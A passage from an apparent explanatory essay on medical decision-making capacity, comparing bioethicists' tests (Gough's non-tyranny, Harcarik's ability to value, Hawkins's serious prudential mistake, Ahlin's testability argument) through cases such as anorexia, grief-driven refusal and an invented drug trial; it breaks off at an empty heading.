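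White opposes discounting pathological values, partly because doctors already equate illness with incapacity too readily. In a 1994 study of 2,100 physicians, most wrongly believed that certain disorders, such as dementia, establish incapacity. White would rather let doctors override some competent decisions, under strict guidelines, than call those decisions incompetent. This keeps judgments of capacity accurate, but it gives up the rule that a patient with capacity has the final say. She acknowledges that it also conflicts with established law and could invite abuse.

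### Telling growth from alteration

The underlying difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that new values can be authentic. A man who once expected to accept anything that might prolong his life may refuse a second course of chemotherapy because of what he learned from being ill. Another man might refuse because the illness had affected his brain. An assessor who knows only that each has changed his mind cannot tell the two cases apart.

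Pugh's emphasis on gradual change is one possible answer. He compares a changing character to a raft that sailors rebuild at sea, fitting each new plank to those already in place. Most people change in this way, but bereavement or conversion can change a person suddenly, and a drug or illness can alter values slowly. Suppose the treatment in the drug trial lowered the man's weight on staying as he is by 0.01 a week, from 0.6 towards 0.3, and raised his weight on helping research by the same amount. He would switch from withdrawing to continuing in the seventh week, when his weight on staying as he is reached 0.53, and would probably never notice a change. Anorexia and dementia also tend to develop gradually.

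Reflection helps more. Pugh allows that even a desire produced by subliminal advertising can become a person's own if she learns its source and decides to keep it, as the violinist kept her love of playing. He concedes that subtle influences give people no reason to reflect, but an assessor could give them one. She could tell the man in the trial that his priorities have shifted since the treatment began and ask what he thinks about it. He would judge the shift by his present priorities, so he would probably say that he is glad. She would learn more from the accountant's answer, because he can judge his new faith with the same honesty, affection for his children and sense of evidence that he had before he found it.

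An assessor can also ask the person to explain why a value changed, since a reason for the change is better evidence of growth than a reason for the value. The man in the trial can explain that research matters because it may help thousands of people, but he could have said so before the treatment. He cannot explain why it matters more to him than it did last month, when he has learned nothing new about research or about himself. The surgeon can explain why her grandchildren matter more to her than they used to.

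Being able to give a reason for a changed value is not conclusive evidence that the value fits the rest of the person, because people invent reasons. Hope and colleagues thought that a patient with anorexia might say she would rather risk death than gain weight only because her doctor had asked her to justify a refusal, without having clearly held that preference before. The lack of a reason proves even less. Many people care less about adventure at 60 than they did at 30 and could not say why, but nobody doubts that they may decide about their own hip surgery.

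According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychiatrist Scott Kim would have an assessor ask whether the patient is acting out of character and, if so, whether the new values arose with a mental disorder or after some event related to illness. A depressed man who stopped his medication three weeks ago, and soon afterwards began to want to die, would raise concern on both counts. The accountant and the surgeon would raise it only on the first. Kim does not think concern on both counts is enough to find incapacity, because an assessor could mistake a real change of mind for a symptom. The encyclopedia's objection is that this caution leaves many patients in troubling cases with the right to refuse treatment.

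## Testing how a person values instead of what they value

Kim also worked with Harcarik and colleagues on a test that does not depend on whether a patient is acting in character. Assessors would check that the patient can value things, without judging which things she values. Gough would add a different condition, that the person can resist any single feeling or wish that bears on the decision. Someone who does well on the MacCAT-T could still fail either test, and neither gives an assessor grounds to object to an unusual value.

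### Four parts of the ability to value

A woman deciding whether to have a flu vaccine may know how well it works, what side effects to expect and how long the trip to the clinic will take. None of this gives her a reason to go or stay home unless something matters to her. If she cares more about her family's health than about losing an hour, she has a reason to go. Harcarik and colleagues use an example like this to argue that nobody can deliberate without values, and that a test of capacity should therefore cover the ability to use them.

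They divide the ability into four parts and give an example of what can go wrong with each.

- **Having values.** A severely depressed man has no wish to live and no wish to die. He refuses treatment, but he also says he does not care what the doctors do. He has no reasons for any option, so his refusal is only a preference for inaction.
- **Having access to them.** A patient whose only possible treatment is an injection is terrified of needles. She said earlier that she wanted the treatment and she still understands why she should want it, but her fear shuts out everything else she cares about.
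- **Reasoning with them.** A man with schizophrenia agrees to have a pacemaker when a reassuring senior cardiologist talks to him. Over two days he repeatedly refuses when a junior doctor tries to take him to the operating room. His mood determines his answer each time, and no decision lasts long enough for anyone to carry it out.
- **Acting on the result.** A patient with an addiction thinks it through, concludes that he should not use the drug, and then gives in to the impulse.

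People often act on their values without thinking about them, so the test does not require conscious deliberation. But if a person has the ability being tested, it should be possible to reconstruct the reasons behind her decision.

### When an impairment is enough

People's values conflict or fail to cover new situations, and people make choices that they themselves consider mistaken. Harcarik and colleagues would therefore find incapacity only if a person's ability to value is substantially impaired. They point out that most people with addictions who give in to an impulse still count as competent. They leave it to the assessor's experience and judgement to decide how severe the impairment must be, so two assessors could agree that a patient failed to act on his values and still disagree about whether he has capacity.

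The impairment must also result from some dysfunction of the mind or brain. The patient does not need a diagnosis, but an assessor must be able to explain the failure in terms that current clinical science accepts. This requirement mainly guards against error, since an assessor who disliked a patient's values could otherwise too easily mistake them for a sign that something was wrong with her. The assessor looks for what caused a failure in the ability and, unlike in the argument about pathological values, does not discount a value because an illness produced it.

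According to Hass, Kim's earlier version of the test also required a patient's values to be inconsistent in a way that made them inauthentic. An assessor could presume that a severely depressed man would not prefer death if he were well, and Kim called the depressed judgement "an enemy within". Hass objected that a person who has nearly died may have excellent reasons to abandon long-held values. He added that a test of consistency would make a good decision look suspicious in a patient who nearly always chooses badly, such as a man with lifelong alcohol dependence who might accept rehabilitation once after refusing it every other time.

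The 2024 account omits this condition, so it avoids both objections. But the condition was the only part of Kim's test that could have counted against someone whose values had changed but whose ability to value was intact.

### Patients with anorexia and a patient who wants an amputation

Harcarik and colleagues think that patients with anorexia can have different impairments, and that some may have none. They quote a woman interviewed by Hope and colleagues who felt that part of her wanted help while another part was screaming at her to run 600 miles the other way. She had access to her values but could not resolve the conflict between them, which Harcarik and colleagues regard as a problem with reasoning. They take the same view of a patient who judges that treatment would be better for her overall but refuses it because of her emotions.

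A third patient remembered her mother bringing a bowl of melon to the hospital. She wanted very much to eat it, but her hands shook and she could not. She had decided to eat, so her impairment was in acting on that decision.

An assessor would need a long conversation to tell these patients apart, and would then have to decide whether the impairment was severe enough.

The 34-year-old woman Tarasenko-Struc describes, who would risk death rather than give up her anorexia, would probably pass this test. She knows what she cares about, can explain how it bears on her choice, and acts on it. The test helps most with patients who are in conflict with themselves, and is of little use with those who worry clinicians because they feel no conflict.

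Harcarik and colleagues explicitly accept that someone with very unusual wishes can have capacity. A person with body integrity identity disorder feels that a healthy limb is not part of him, and wants it removed because the feeling distresses him. He compares a future with this distress to a future without the limb, gives priority to relief from distress, and decides to have the amputation. In some cases amputation does relieve the distress. His sense that the limb is alien is pathological, but he can identify his values, apply them and act on them, so Harcarik and colleagues see no reason to deny that he has capacity.

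Someone who discounts pathological values would find this case harder. The man's wish for an amputation would probably fade if the feeling of alienation did, so they would have to say that the wish was not his own. Harcarik and colleagues avoid this conclusion because they consider pathology only after finding a fault in the ability.

### One desire that reshapes the others

Gough is concerned with patients who no longer feel conflicted. Their wish to lose weight began before the illness and came to organise the rest of their feelings. When someone confronted them with wanting both to live and to keep losing weight, they often gave up the wish to live and said they did not mind dying.

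A patient like this can do well on every test of authenticity, whether the test concerns where her wish came from, whether she endorses it or how well it fits with everything else she now wants. On Pugh's coherence account, any remaining wish to live would be the attitude that did not fit. But Gough thinks her attitudes agree only because one has overpowered the others, a problem he calls tyrannical coherence. He claims it affects a significant group of people with anorexia, though not most of them, and suspects it also occurs in depression and addiction.

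Someone who judges values by their origin could reply that the wish to be thin even if it means dying is a new wish, caused by the illness. Gough compares this with waking up wanting toast and finding no bread. Someone who then goes out to buy a loaf has not acquired a second desire, for toast even if it means a trip to the shop. He thinks a desire can grow stronger without becoming a different desire. This answers the claim that the wish is new, but a critic could still say that the illness made the original wish stronger.

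### Deriving the condition of non-tyranny

Gough identifies three marks of a tyrannical state. By a state he means any emotion, mood, urge, desire or value.

- **Fixity.** The state does not respond as it should to the person's other attitudes, even when they give her overwhelming reason to change it. It may come and go, but it does so regardless of reasons.
- **Direct motivational force.** The state pushes her to act even after she has decided against it, and resisting it is exhausting. Some patients with anorexia no longer want to lose weight and still find it a constant struggle to gain any.
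- **Inner influence.** The state changes her other beliefs and wishes to fit itself. A man who is giving up smoking may find himself convinced that one cigarette cannot hurt, or that he would prefer a shorter life with cigarettes.

He then works out which combinations undermine autonomy.

| The state | Example | Is the action autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, without force or influence | A man who stopped smoking long ago will always want a cigarette, but can easily ignore the wish | Yes |
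| Forceful or influential, but easy to reject on reflection | A woman could stop wanting to lose weight with little effort | Not obviously undermined |
| Forceful and sudden, but not fixed | A man kicks a dog on an impulse that he had no chance to reject | No |
| Fixed and forceful | A smoker gives in after an exhausting struggle | Not fully |
| Fixed and influential | A former smoker starts again after the wish has reshaped his other attitudes | Not fully |

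A person can resist a mental state by changing it or by keeping it from affecting what she does. If the state is fixed, she cannot change it. If it has motivational force or inner influence, she cannot keep it from affecting her decision. Fixity together with either of the other two is therefore enough to undermine autonomy. A sudden urge can also undermine autonomy without being fixed, because it leaves her no time to resist.

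Gough uses these cases to derive non-tyranny, the condition that a person has capacity for a decision only if she can resist the influence of any given state on it. A patient could understand, retain and use the information about starvation, recognise that it counts against her other goals, and still be unable to decide anything except to go on starving.

The court in E's case came close to this idea when, according to the BMJ, it called her compulsion to avoid calories "the card that trumps all others". But it treated the compulsion as a failure to weigh information, whereas Gough would treat the inability to resist it as a separate fault.

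Gough would also judge that the patients with emotionally unstable personality disorder whom hospitals turn away lack capacity, because their suicidal urges are sudden and powerful. Under Gough's approach, an assessor could ask only whether a patient from another culture can resist a value's influence and consider the other relevant information, not whether she gives that value too much weight.

### Being unable to resist and refusing to

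A person with a deep commitment can pass a strict test of resistance. Gough uses himself as an example. He is vegan because he cares about animals, and he does not expect that ever to change. He refuses to act against this value, but he could easily decide to eat meat, and he would change his mind if someone proved that animals do not suffer. His other attitudes support the value, and it remains sensitive to them. Someone who devotes her life to a single cause can pass in the same way. She need not be able to stand apart from all her feelings at once, because the test concerns only the power of a single mental state.

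This distinction is harder to apply to a patient with tyrannical coherence. Her other attitudes also support her wish to be thin, because the wish has reshaped them. She differs from the vegan in that he would reconsider if given a strong reason on the other side, while she would find a way to dismiss it.

The philosopher Hanna Pickard argues that people with addictions and personality disorders can control their behaviour. Some choose money over drugs when offered the choice, and many stop using drugs as they acquire responsibilities and other sources of enjoyment. She infers that they had the necessary willpower and needed enough motivation to use it. Gough replies that a new motive may give a person an ability he lacked before. Gough's father smoked from the age of 12 and wanted to stop for years, but could not until he had children. On this view, treatment or encouragement might give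 a patient capacity without weakening her urge.

### The will to live

The will to live can have all three marks. It is very hard to lose, it resists contrary reasons, and people may adjust their other beliefs to fit it. Gough accepts that it is sometimes tyrannical and undermines autonomy. He thinks this helps explain why a person who betrays a friend under threat of death does not act autonomously. But some people can sacrifice themselves for a cause, and if such a person chooses to live, the choice is autonomous because she could have resisted the will to live.

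Gough applies the same reasoning to a cancer patient who has long thought his treatment should stop, but loses his nerve at the last moment and accepts more. If the patient could not resist his will to live, his acceptance was not autonomous. Some people who have discussed this case with Gough think it would be wrong not to treat the man. Gough replies that treatment might be in the patient's best interests even though the decision is not autonomous.

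This answer is hard to accept if many patients are in that position. Most people who accept life-saving emergency surgery have never tested whether they could refuse it. Severe, unrelenting pain might also be both fixed and forceful, so a patient who could not resist the wish for relief would lack capacity to agree to an operation that would end the pain. In both cases someone else would have the legal authority to decide, even if the result was the same. The presumption of capacity would protect most of these patients in practice, but only because nobody would investigate them. Gough also accepts that parents who cannot help protecting their children act without full autonomy, and says that giving up some autonomy for love can be part of a good life. This is a plausible view of autonomy, but it makes non-tyranny an awkward condition for the right to make medical decisions.

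### Whether an assessor could tell

Gough concedes that it is hard to find out whether someone can resist a state, partly because a patient may falsely claim that she can. He points out that researchers have validated questionnaires for the relevant disorders that measure how well people regulate their emotions. These cannot show whether a particular wish is tyrannical, but assessors use general cognitive tests as evidence even though those tests cannot show whether a patient understands a particular operation.

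Gough responds to the worry that his condition invites the circular reasoning Boyle complained of. He answers that some assessors already reason this way, and that his condition would require them to show more than the Code of Practice does. Even so, an assessor can't tell from a refusal alone whether the person could not or would not do otherwise. Failed attempts are better evidence, as with the woman who tried to eat the melon. A patient whose attitudes have come to agree completely may never make such an attempt, so the evidence is likely to be weakest in the cases that led Gough to propose the condition.

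Harcarik and colleagues face similar problems. Both the assessor and the patient may be unaware of the patient's real motives, and a failure in one part of the ability can look like a failure in another. An apathetic patient, for example, may also seem unable to reason with his values or act on them. Harcarik and colleagues therefore don't want assessors to use its four parts as a checklist, and want them to explore the ability only when a patient's other abilities seem intact but some dysfunction still appears to affect the decision.

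They argue that the four abilities model can deal with the difficult patients only if assessors stretch appreciation to include the ability to value. They admit they have no data on how well their own criterion would work and propose collecting some.

Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2021), in *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice*, examined all 131 published judgments from the Court of Protection, and from appeals against its decisions, that gave reasons for a finding about capacity. They sorted the reasons into nine kinds, described in *Broad concepts and messy realities*, including being unable to grasp information and being unable to imagine things or think abstractly. Judges mostly linked a failure to grasp information to the statutory word "understand", but sometimes to "use or weigh". A similar study could test whether different assessors attribute the same patient's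 difficulty to the same part of the ability to value.

### A person whose values someone has replaced

Suppose that someone replaces a person's values and leaves no inner conflict. The person still has values and can call on them, weigh them and act on the result. Harcarik and colleagues observe that values usually change gradually and a few at a time, but they do not make this a condition of capacity. Even if the replacement counted as a brain dysfunction, it would not have impaired the person's ability to use values in this way. For the same reason, they judge that the patient who wants an amputation has capacity.

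The man in the invented drug trial also passes this test, because he still responds to reasons even though the treatment changed his weights. If he learned that taking part helped research much less than he had thought, and lowered its score for that from 0.9 to below 0.4, he would withdraw even with his new weights. A man with a tyrannical wish to continue would instead persuade himself that the trial was useful after all, or that he had never much liked the way he was.

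Gough contrasts the patient who has anorexia with Beth, whom brainwashers gave the values of her fellow philosopher Ann. The brainwashers interfered with Beth in the past, but nothing is interfering with her now. If Ann's attitudes interact harmoniously, so do Beth's, whereas one of the patient's desires still overpowers the rest. Gough thinks Pugh may have accepted the patient's refusal because he missed this difference. Non-tyranny gives Gough no reason to deny that Beth has capacity, though he could deny it on other grounds because non-tyranny is only a necessary condition.

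Beth may never be able to lose her passion for philosophy, but she can still satisfy non-tyranny if she is able to put it aside for a week to look after a sick friend.

The contrast is less clear when an illness has finished reshaping someone. Gough allows that a person may be unable to resist a state because it has "already wreaked such havoc" on her inner life. If past damage can count against a patient whose illness removed every competing value, he needs to explain why the brainwashers' damage to Beth does not count. He could say that one of the patient's own states damaged her, while outsiders damaged Beth. But that would make the origin of a person's present condition matter, and he designed non-tyranny to identify what is wrong with patients whose desires have innocent origins.

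There is a good case for passing Beth. Harcarik and colleagues think others should respect people's decisions because living by one's values is an important part of a good life, and Beth can still live by the values she has. The brainwashers have already taken away the life she would have chosen, and if doctors found that she lacked capacity, she would lose control of her new life too. A test that failed her because of her past would have to avoid failing converts and people changed by grief.

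The main objection is that both tests could help whoever replaced the person's values. A researcher who wanted a volunteer could change someone's priorities and then ask for her consent, knowing that she would pass. Bromwich and Millum (2026) offer part of an answer in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*. They treat competence as only one condition of valid consent. Consent must also be voluntary, and they argue that coercion and deceptive manipulation undermine voluntariness. The volunteer's consent could therefore be invalid even though she has capacity. This answer would not help a surgeon whose patient refuses an operation because someone else manipulated her.

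Bromwich and Millum also separate two rights that usually go together. They think the power to give consent requires only the capacity to value, while a claim against interference for one's own good requires the capacity to be responsible for one's actions. They imagine Medhi, a regular blood donor with moderate dementia, who cannot remember the difference between giving blood and giving plasma. In their view, he can still consent to give blood, but others may step in if he agrees to a risky trial of a cancer drug.

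Beth can value, so she can consent. She also seems to meet the conditions for responsibility that Bromwich and Millum adopt, which are acting voluntarily and understanding what one is doing. But Mele denies that people are responsible for some actions that result from suddenly implanted values. Someone who accepted both views could say that Beth can consent to an operation, but that others need not always defer to her when her new values lead her to harm herself. Bromwich and Millum do not draw this conclusion, and the exception would be narrow, because Beth's refusal of a knee operation would still bind her doctors unless her old values had ruled out even wanting to refuse it.

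## Judging whether a choice is a mistake by the person's own standards

Beth's doctors could apply both of these tests without asking whether the operation she refuses would make her life better. In *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity*, Hawkins (2023) argues that assessors should ask this in a small number of cases. Hawkins defines the capacity to make medical decisions as the ability to track one's own interests at least as well as most people can.

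Buchanan and Brock judge a decision by its form, such as whether it is coherent and serves the person's aims. Hawkins thinks form matters because people who cannot connect means to ends will probably not get what they want. In medicine, unless we learn otherwise, we assume that patients want what is good for them. Doctors test capacity in order to balance people's freedom against their well-being, and the test has to be one that most adults pass. Hawkins concludes that the people who need protection are those who look after their own interests less well than most.

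Patients sometimes choose worse care to save money or to spare their families, and Hawkins accepts that they are allowed to. Someone who can look after herself is free to put her interests aside, but Hawkins thinks this freedom means little to someone who cannot look after herself.

### Terence and Donna

Hawkins tests her definition on two imaginary patients. Terence learned two years ago that he has anorexia. He was stable for a while, but his weight has fallen so far that he will probably die unless doctors feed him. He refuses. He says he knows that he is ill and very thin and that he may die, but he would rather die than put on weight. He passes the MacCAT-T, so nobody admits him to hospital, and he dies in his flat several weeks later. Hawkins based him loosely on the patients Tan and colleagues interviewed.

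Donna is a visual artist in her mid-fifties who has diabetes. Some years ago she lost a leg and became depressed, but she responded well to treatment and went back to enjoying her work and her friends. When she learns that she must lose the other leg, she seems to accept it. Right after the operation, she refuses all treatment except comfort care. She doesn't want antibiotics even if an infection will kill her. A psychiatrist learns that her husband had visited the hospital to tell her he was leaving her. She has all four abilities, so her doctors respect her refusal, and within days she dies of an infection.

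Donna's case is adapted from one by Jodi Halpern, who thinks extreme emotion can give a person false beliefs about her future that evidence can't change while the emotion lasts. Hawkins doubts that an assessor would classify this as a failure of appreciation, though it sounds like one, because the emotion mainly affects what Donna wants. She wants to avoid facing her grief, and refusing antibiotics serves that aim.

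### Why Hawkins requires two conditions

Hawkins keeps the four abilities as necessary for capacity. A person who has them lacks capacity for a particular decision only if both of the following are true:

1. There is good evidence that she is now making a serious prudential mistake.
2. She is known to have a condition that is known to make such mistakes more likely than usual.

A serious prudential mistake is an irrevocable choice that is much worse for the person than an easily available alternative. Choosing death is such a mistake if the life the patient gives up would have contained significantly more good than bad. Hawkins does not offer a full theory of welfare but relies on three things that almost any theory takes into account: happiness, meaning a generally positive outlook on life; engagement with the people and projects that matter to the person; and physical or mental suffering.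 An assessor has to estimate how the particular patient would experience each.

She would leave this work to several specially trained professionals, who would have to justify their views to one another in these terms. If they could not agree that the choice was a serious mistake, the patient would decide.

Without the first condition, a diagnosis would be enough to take away a patient's right to decide. Without the second, doctors could overrule anyone about to make a terrible choice, and people would lose the freedom to make mistakes. Hawkins makes this objection to Pickering and colleagues, who argue that the harmfulness of a decision can sometimes show that a person is incapable of making it. The objection may also apply to Hass, who borrows Hawkins's concept of a serious prudential mistake and wants capacity assessments to be openly biased against such mistakes.

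Together, the criteria are meant to identify serious mistakes that result from a relevant condition. An otherwise healthy 30-year-old man who keeps putting off treatment for a curable cancer because he hates hospitals may be making a serious mistake, but he has no relevant condition, so the decision remains his. A woman with anorexia who declines a flu vaccine has a relevant condition but is not making a serious mistake, so she also keeps the right to decide.

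The condition need not be a diagnosis. Psychiatrists gave Hawkins different answers about whether Donna had a diagnosable condition, because depression has to last for some time before it counts as clinical. Hawkins would group Donna with people who, just after life-changing news, cannot think or care about their likely future. A group could be narrower than a diagnosis, such as people who have had anorexia for less than a certain number of years. Its members must have more in common than a tendency to choose badly. If such groups prove too hard to define clearly, Hawkins would use diagnoses instead.

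She acknowledges that the research needed to support this has not yet been done. Deaths from anorexia would not be enough evidence, because choosing death is not always a mistake. Researchers would have to follow patients over time and compare the lives of those who recover fully with those who do not.

Even with such data, "more likely than usual" is a weak standard. Suppose 2 in 100 ordinary patients make a serious mistake about some treatment, compared with 3 in 100 patients with a certain condition. If the condition never prevents a mistake, it accounts for only one of those three, and the other two would have happened anyway. An assessor who took the decision away from all three patients would be right about the cause in one case and wrong in two. If the rate among patients with the condition were 20 in 100, the condition would account for nine mistakes in ten. Hawkins's proposal needs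 a figure for how large the difference must be, but she does not give one.

### How this differs from plain paternalism

Paternalism means acting against someone's will for her own good, and people object to it mainly when the person is a competent adult. Hawkins therefore argues that calling her proposal paternalistic begs the question, because the proposal is about who is competent. This reply is not enough on its own, since anyone could escape the charge by narrowing the definition of competence. A hospital could do so by defining every patient who refuses treatment as incompetent.

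Her better reply is that society accepts that ordinary adults decide well enough, although they sometimes make disastrous mistakes. She sets her threshold at that ordinary level, so anyone who reaches it keeps the same freedom to choose badly as everyone else.

Assessors would also have to judge a choice by how it will turn out for the particular patient. A surgeon who could not bear to live without legs must not assume that Donna can't either. Hawkins admits that her proposal breaks the rule of value neutrality as usually understood, because assessors would sometimes consider how a choice based on a patient's present values will affect that patient's welfare. She thinks it still serves the rule's two purposes, which are to stop others from imposing their values on patients and to protect the freedom to make mistakes.

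The proposal is hard to reconcile with English law. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a person does not lack capacity "merely because he makes an unwise decision", and Hawkins could reply that she never relies on the decision alone. But a person must also be unable to do one of the things listed in section 3, and Terence can do them all unless a court reads "use or weigh" very broadly.

### Replies from other bioethicists

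In *The True Self and Decision-Making Capacity*, a commentary published with Hawkins's article in *The American Journal of Bioethics*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) suggest that her test depends on authenticity, although she does not present it that way. They think that whether a choice is a prudential mistake depends largely on what is stable and central in the person. On this reading, Terence's and Donna's choices do not reflect who they really are. Toomey and colleagues offer this as a friendly interpretation and allow that a prudential mistake may differ from a mistake by the standards of the true self.

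Toomey and colleagues also think Hawkins owes an explanation of why the true self should matter only for patients who pass the cognitive test. Their experiments suggest that many people would respect a choice that reflects the true self even if the patient's cognitive abilities are poor. Hawkins's definition contains the beginnings of an answer, since a person who cannot understand her options is also unlikely to track her interests.

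*Appreciating Your Interests* (McMillan and Pickering, 2024) also connects Hawkins's account with authenticity and with Buchanan and Brock's requirement of stable values, and then turns to a test of appreciation. A fuller notion of appreciation, like the one Buchanan and Brock wanted, might require a patient to grasp what her life would probably be like after treatment. Donna would probably fail this test because she cannot imagine enjoying her work and friends again. Terence might pass, because he could agree that he would probably recover and be glad of it, but still say that he does not want to become that person. Appreciation therefore seems able to replace Hawkins's conditions in cases of shock, but not when a patient can foresee his recovery and rejects it.

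Another commentary, *From Personal Interests to Practical Wisdom* (2024), proposes treating competence as practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for the ability to see what matters in a situation and act well on it. Sullivan-Bissett's *The Role of Emotions and Values in Competence* discusses an earlier version of this approach. Its supporters developed that version from two cases of obsessive compulsive disorder, after comparing four other ways of judging competence. Practical wisdom suits Donna's case, because a wise person would know not to choose death on the day her husband leaves. But Aristotle thought wisdom was rare, so most adults would fail a test that required it. If wisdom also includes having good aims, an assessor would have to judge Terence's aims directly, whereas Hawkins asks only how his life would go for him.

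Someone who thinks capacity should be judged by abilities alone would leave welfare out of the assessment. On this view, the right to decide does not depend on how things turn out, and a prediction that a patient will be glad of treatment is no reason to force it on her. Emily Largent's *Capacity, Disability, and Hedonic Adaptation* (2024) discusses Dax Cowart, whose case tests this view. An explosion in 1973 burned 65 per cent of his body. He repeatedly told his doctors that he did not want treatment, and a psychiatrist found that he had capacity, but the doctors treated him for months in what he later called "pure hell". He lost an eye and parts of his fingers, became depressed and attempted suicide. He also earned a law degree and married several times.

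With hindsight, an assessor might say that refusing treatment would have been a serious mistake for him, though his depression makes this far from certain. She might also have put him in the same group as Donna on the day of the explosion, but that became much less plausible as he kept refusing. People often adapt to disability better than they expect, which supports Hawkins's distrust of what patients want in a crisis. Yet a survivor could value his later life and still believe that his doctors had no right to force it on him. Hawkins's test doesn't address that complaint, because it concerns his interests rather than his authority to decide.

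### Which values fix the mistake

A person's interests depend partly on what she cares about, so a change of values may change what counts as a mistake. Terence presumably once cared about many things more than thinness. He no longer does, but he probably would again after treatment. An assessor could judge his refusal by his past, present or future values.

Hawkins would have an assessor consider how the person will probably view the decision and its consequences as he lives with them. People often adopt a value and later find that pursuing it made them unhappy or deprived them of something that mattered more, and they then think they chose badly. A person's present values are therefore useful but not conclusive evidence of his interests.

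Terence's chances of full recovery are still high, so he is giving up many years that he would find good. His refusal is a serious mistake even though it fits what he now cares about most. His former values probably also imply that it is a mistake, but Hawkins's argument does not rely on them. If he had been unhappy and aimless before he fell ill, the verdict would still depend on whether he would find his life after recovery good.

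Like the women who were grateful after recovery, Terence would be judging by values that treatment had helped to restore. A sceptic could object that this reasoning would justify almost any change that left the person content. The objection has some force, but Hawkins has a partial reply. Pain, exhaustion and misery are bad for someone whether or not he values thinness, so two of her three components of welfare give some reason to prefer recovery independently of the values he would gain from it.

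Suppose a woman of 42 has had anorexia since she was 19. She has gained weight in hospital six times and lost it again within months. She refuses a seventh admission and says exactly what Terence says. Hawkins notes that many patients who have been ill this long are very unlikely to recover fully, and that a significant number report a low quality of life. Hawkins does not call the woman's refusal a good choice, but it is not clearly a very bad one, so the first condition is not met and the woman has capacity.

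Terence and the woman may have the same values, the same diagnosis and equally good reasoning, but on Hawkins's account he lacks capacity and she has it because their prospects differ. If a new drug gave people who had been ill for decades a good chance of full recovery, she could lose capacity on the day it reached her hospital, even if nothing about her mind had changed. Hawkins could reasonably reply that capacity is specific to each decision, and that refusing a promising drug is a different decision from refusing a seventh admission. But the woman may never have been better than Terence at tracking her interests. She keeps the right to decide because nobody can show that she is making a mistake. That is a good reason to leave the decision to her, but it does not show that she has the ability that Hawkins's definition requires.

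Hass's depressed patient, who refuses treatment for an early cancer, also shows how much the judgment depends on prognosis. Hass asks on what grounds anyone could call the refusal a mistake if it fits the outlook of a man who has been severely depressed all his life. Hawkins could answer that the man would be glad to be alive if his depression lifted, and Hass leaves open whether treatment would lift it. But in Kim's example, which Hass adapted, antidepressants and electroconvulsive therapy had already failed, so an assessor using Hawkins's test could be much less confident that the refusal was a mistake.

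Judging a choice by the person's old values and judging it by their new ones give the most clearly different answers when the change is permanent and does not make the person suffer. The thrifty teacher whose head injury leaves him wanting sports cars, and no longer caring about his children's inheritance, is not making a medical decision, but Hawkins's reasoning can be applied to him. If his thrift is likely to return, spending his savings is a serious mistake, because he will have to live with the regret. If it will never return and he can still pay his bills, he will enjoy the cars and miss nothing, so he is making no mistake, even though he would have hated the choice before his injury. Toomey and colleagues' interpretation fits Terence and Donna because their old values are likely to come back, but it does not fit the teacher, whose spending might not reflect his true self even if he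 never regretted it.

In *Further Reflections*, Hawkins (2021) takes a similar view of some patients who cannot decide for themselves, agreeing with Mackenzie Graham that decisions for unresponsive patients known to have some hidden awareness should focus on their current interests. There is a good reason for this, since the life will be good or bad for the person who has to live it. The drawback is that a person's former values lose their influence once none of those values remain, and anyone who permanently changes someone's values also changes what will count as a mistake for that person.

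When a change in values is reversible, the person's future standards may not settle whether a choice is a mistake. Suppose the man in the invented drug trial keeps his new weights only while he stays on the treatment, and his old ones return if he withdraws.

| What he does | His weights afterwards (staying as he is, helping research) | How he then rates continuing | How he then rates withdrawing |
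|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Withdraws | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

He will be glad of whichever choice he makes. The totals, 0.69 for continuing and 0.58 for withdrawing, use different weights, so they don't show that continuing is better for him. A large difference in happiness or suffering could settle which choice is better. Otherwise neither choice is a serious mistake, and on Hawkins's account he has capacity either way.

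He would probably keep the right to decide even if continuing were plainly a mistake. Hawkins's second condition requires evidence about how patients like him tend to choose, and no such evidence exists for the first patients to receive a new treatment. Researchers could collect it only by letting some of those patients make the mistake.

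## Whether anyone can tell which values are authentic

Hawkins's test would require assessors to predict how a patient's life will go. If capacity depends on authenticity, they have to find out whether a value is the patient's own, and she could lose the right to refuse surgery if they get it wrong. Ahlin (2017), in *The impossibility of reliably determining the authenticity of desires*, argues that nobody can do this reliably enough to limit consent. A year later, under the name Ahlin Marceta, he published his own test, which uses two signs.

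### Ahlin's argument from testability

Ahlin argues that if doctors are to overrule a patient based on a theory of authenticity, the theory must have consequences that they can observe in another person. He calls this the argument from testability, and it leaves open whether any such theory is true. His test case is Anna, the ballet dancer who refuses a minor operation. She has all four decision-making abilities, and no illness or outside pressure explains her refusal.

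On some theories, Anna's desire is authentic if she would approve of it knowing exactly why she had it. Nobody knows that much about herself. If the approval is only hypothetical, no observation could prove a judgment about authenticity wrong. If her doctors tried to give her that knowledge, they would have to confirm that she had it and that she really approved. Ahlin thinks this would take brain imaging that does not yet exist.

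Under other theories, whether the desire is authentic depends on where it came from. Anna's doctors would have to work out when it formed and whether she controlled how it formed, probably through psychological analysis, a detailed biography and interviews with people who knew her at the time. She would also have to consent to the investigation.

A doctor who wanted to check whether Anna's refusal fits her other desires would need a complete list of them, including those she would have in situations that have not yet arisen. To shorten the list, the doctor would have to decide which desires matter. Even a complete list would show only that the refusal conflicts with Anna's love of dancing, not which of the two to discard. Ahlin gives the example of a woman who surprises everyone close to her by revealing that she is gay. Her attraction to women does not fit what they knew of her, but that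 is no reason to call it inauthentic.

Much of this would also count against the four abilities. An assessor cannot observe a patient's reasoning, so she infers his ability to reason from a sample of what he says, without first listing all his beliefs to check whether his choice follows from them. English law requires her to decide only on the balance of probabilities. She could infer whether he endorses his values in the same way, from what he says when she explains how they changed. Ahlin does not measure how often such inferences are wrong, which Appelbaum would want to know about any new criterion.

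The argument about which desire to discard is stronger, because more information would not settle the choice. A doctor who knew everything Anna had ever wanted would still need a rule for choosing, such as preferring the older desire, and would have to defend that rule on moral grounds. Preferring the older desire would count against the woman who came out.

Ahlin allows that he may have missed some theories, and he leaves out those that judge the content of desires. He also suggests that someone could build a theory around what observers can detect, which is roughly his approach with the two outward signs. In 2017 he thought that doctors who suspected inauthenticity might be obliged to check again that Anna understood her situation, but he did not think their suspicion entitled them to set aside her refusal.

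### What a reliable test would add

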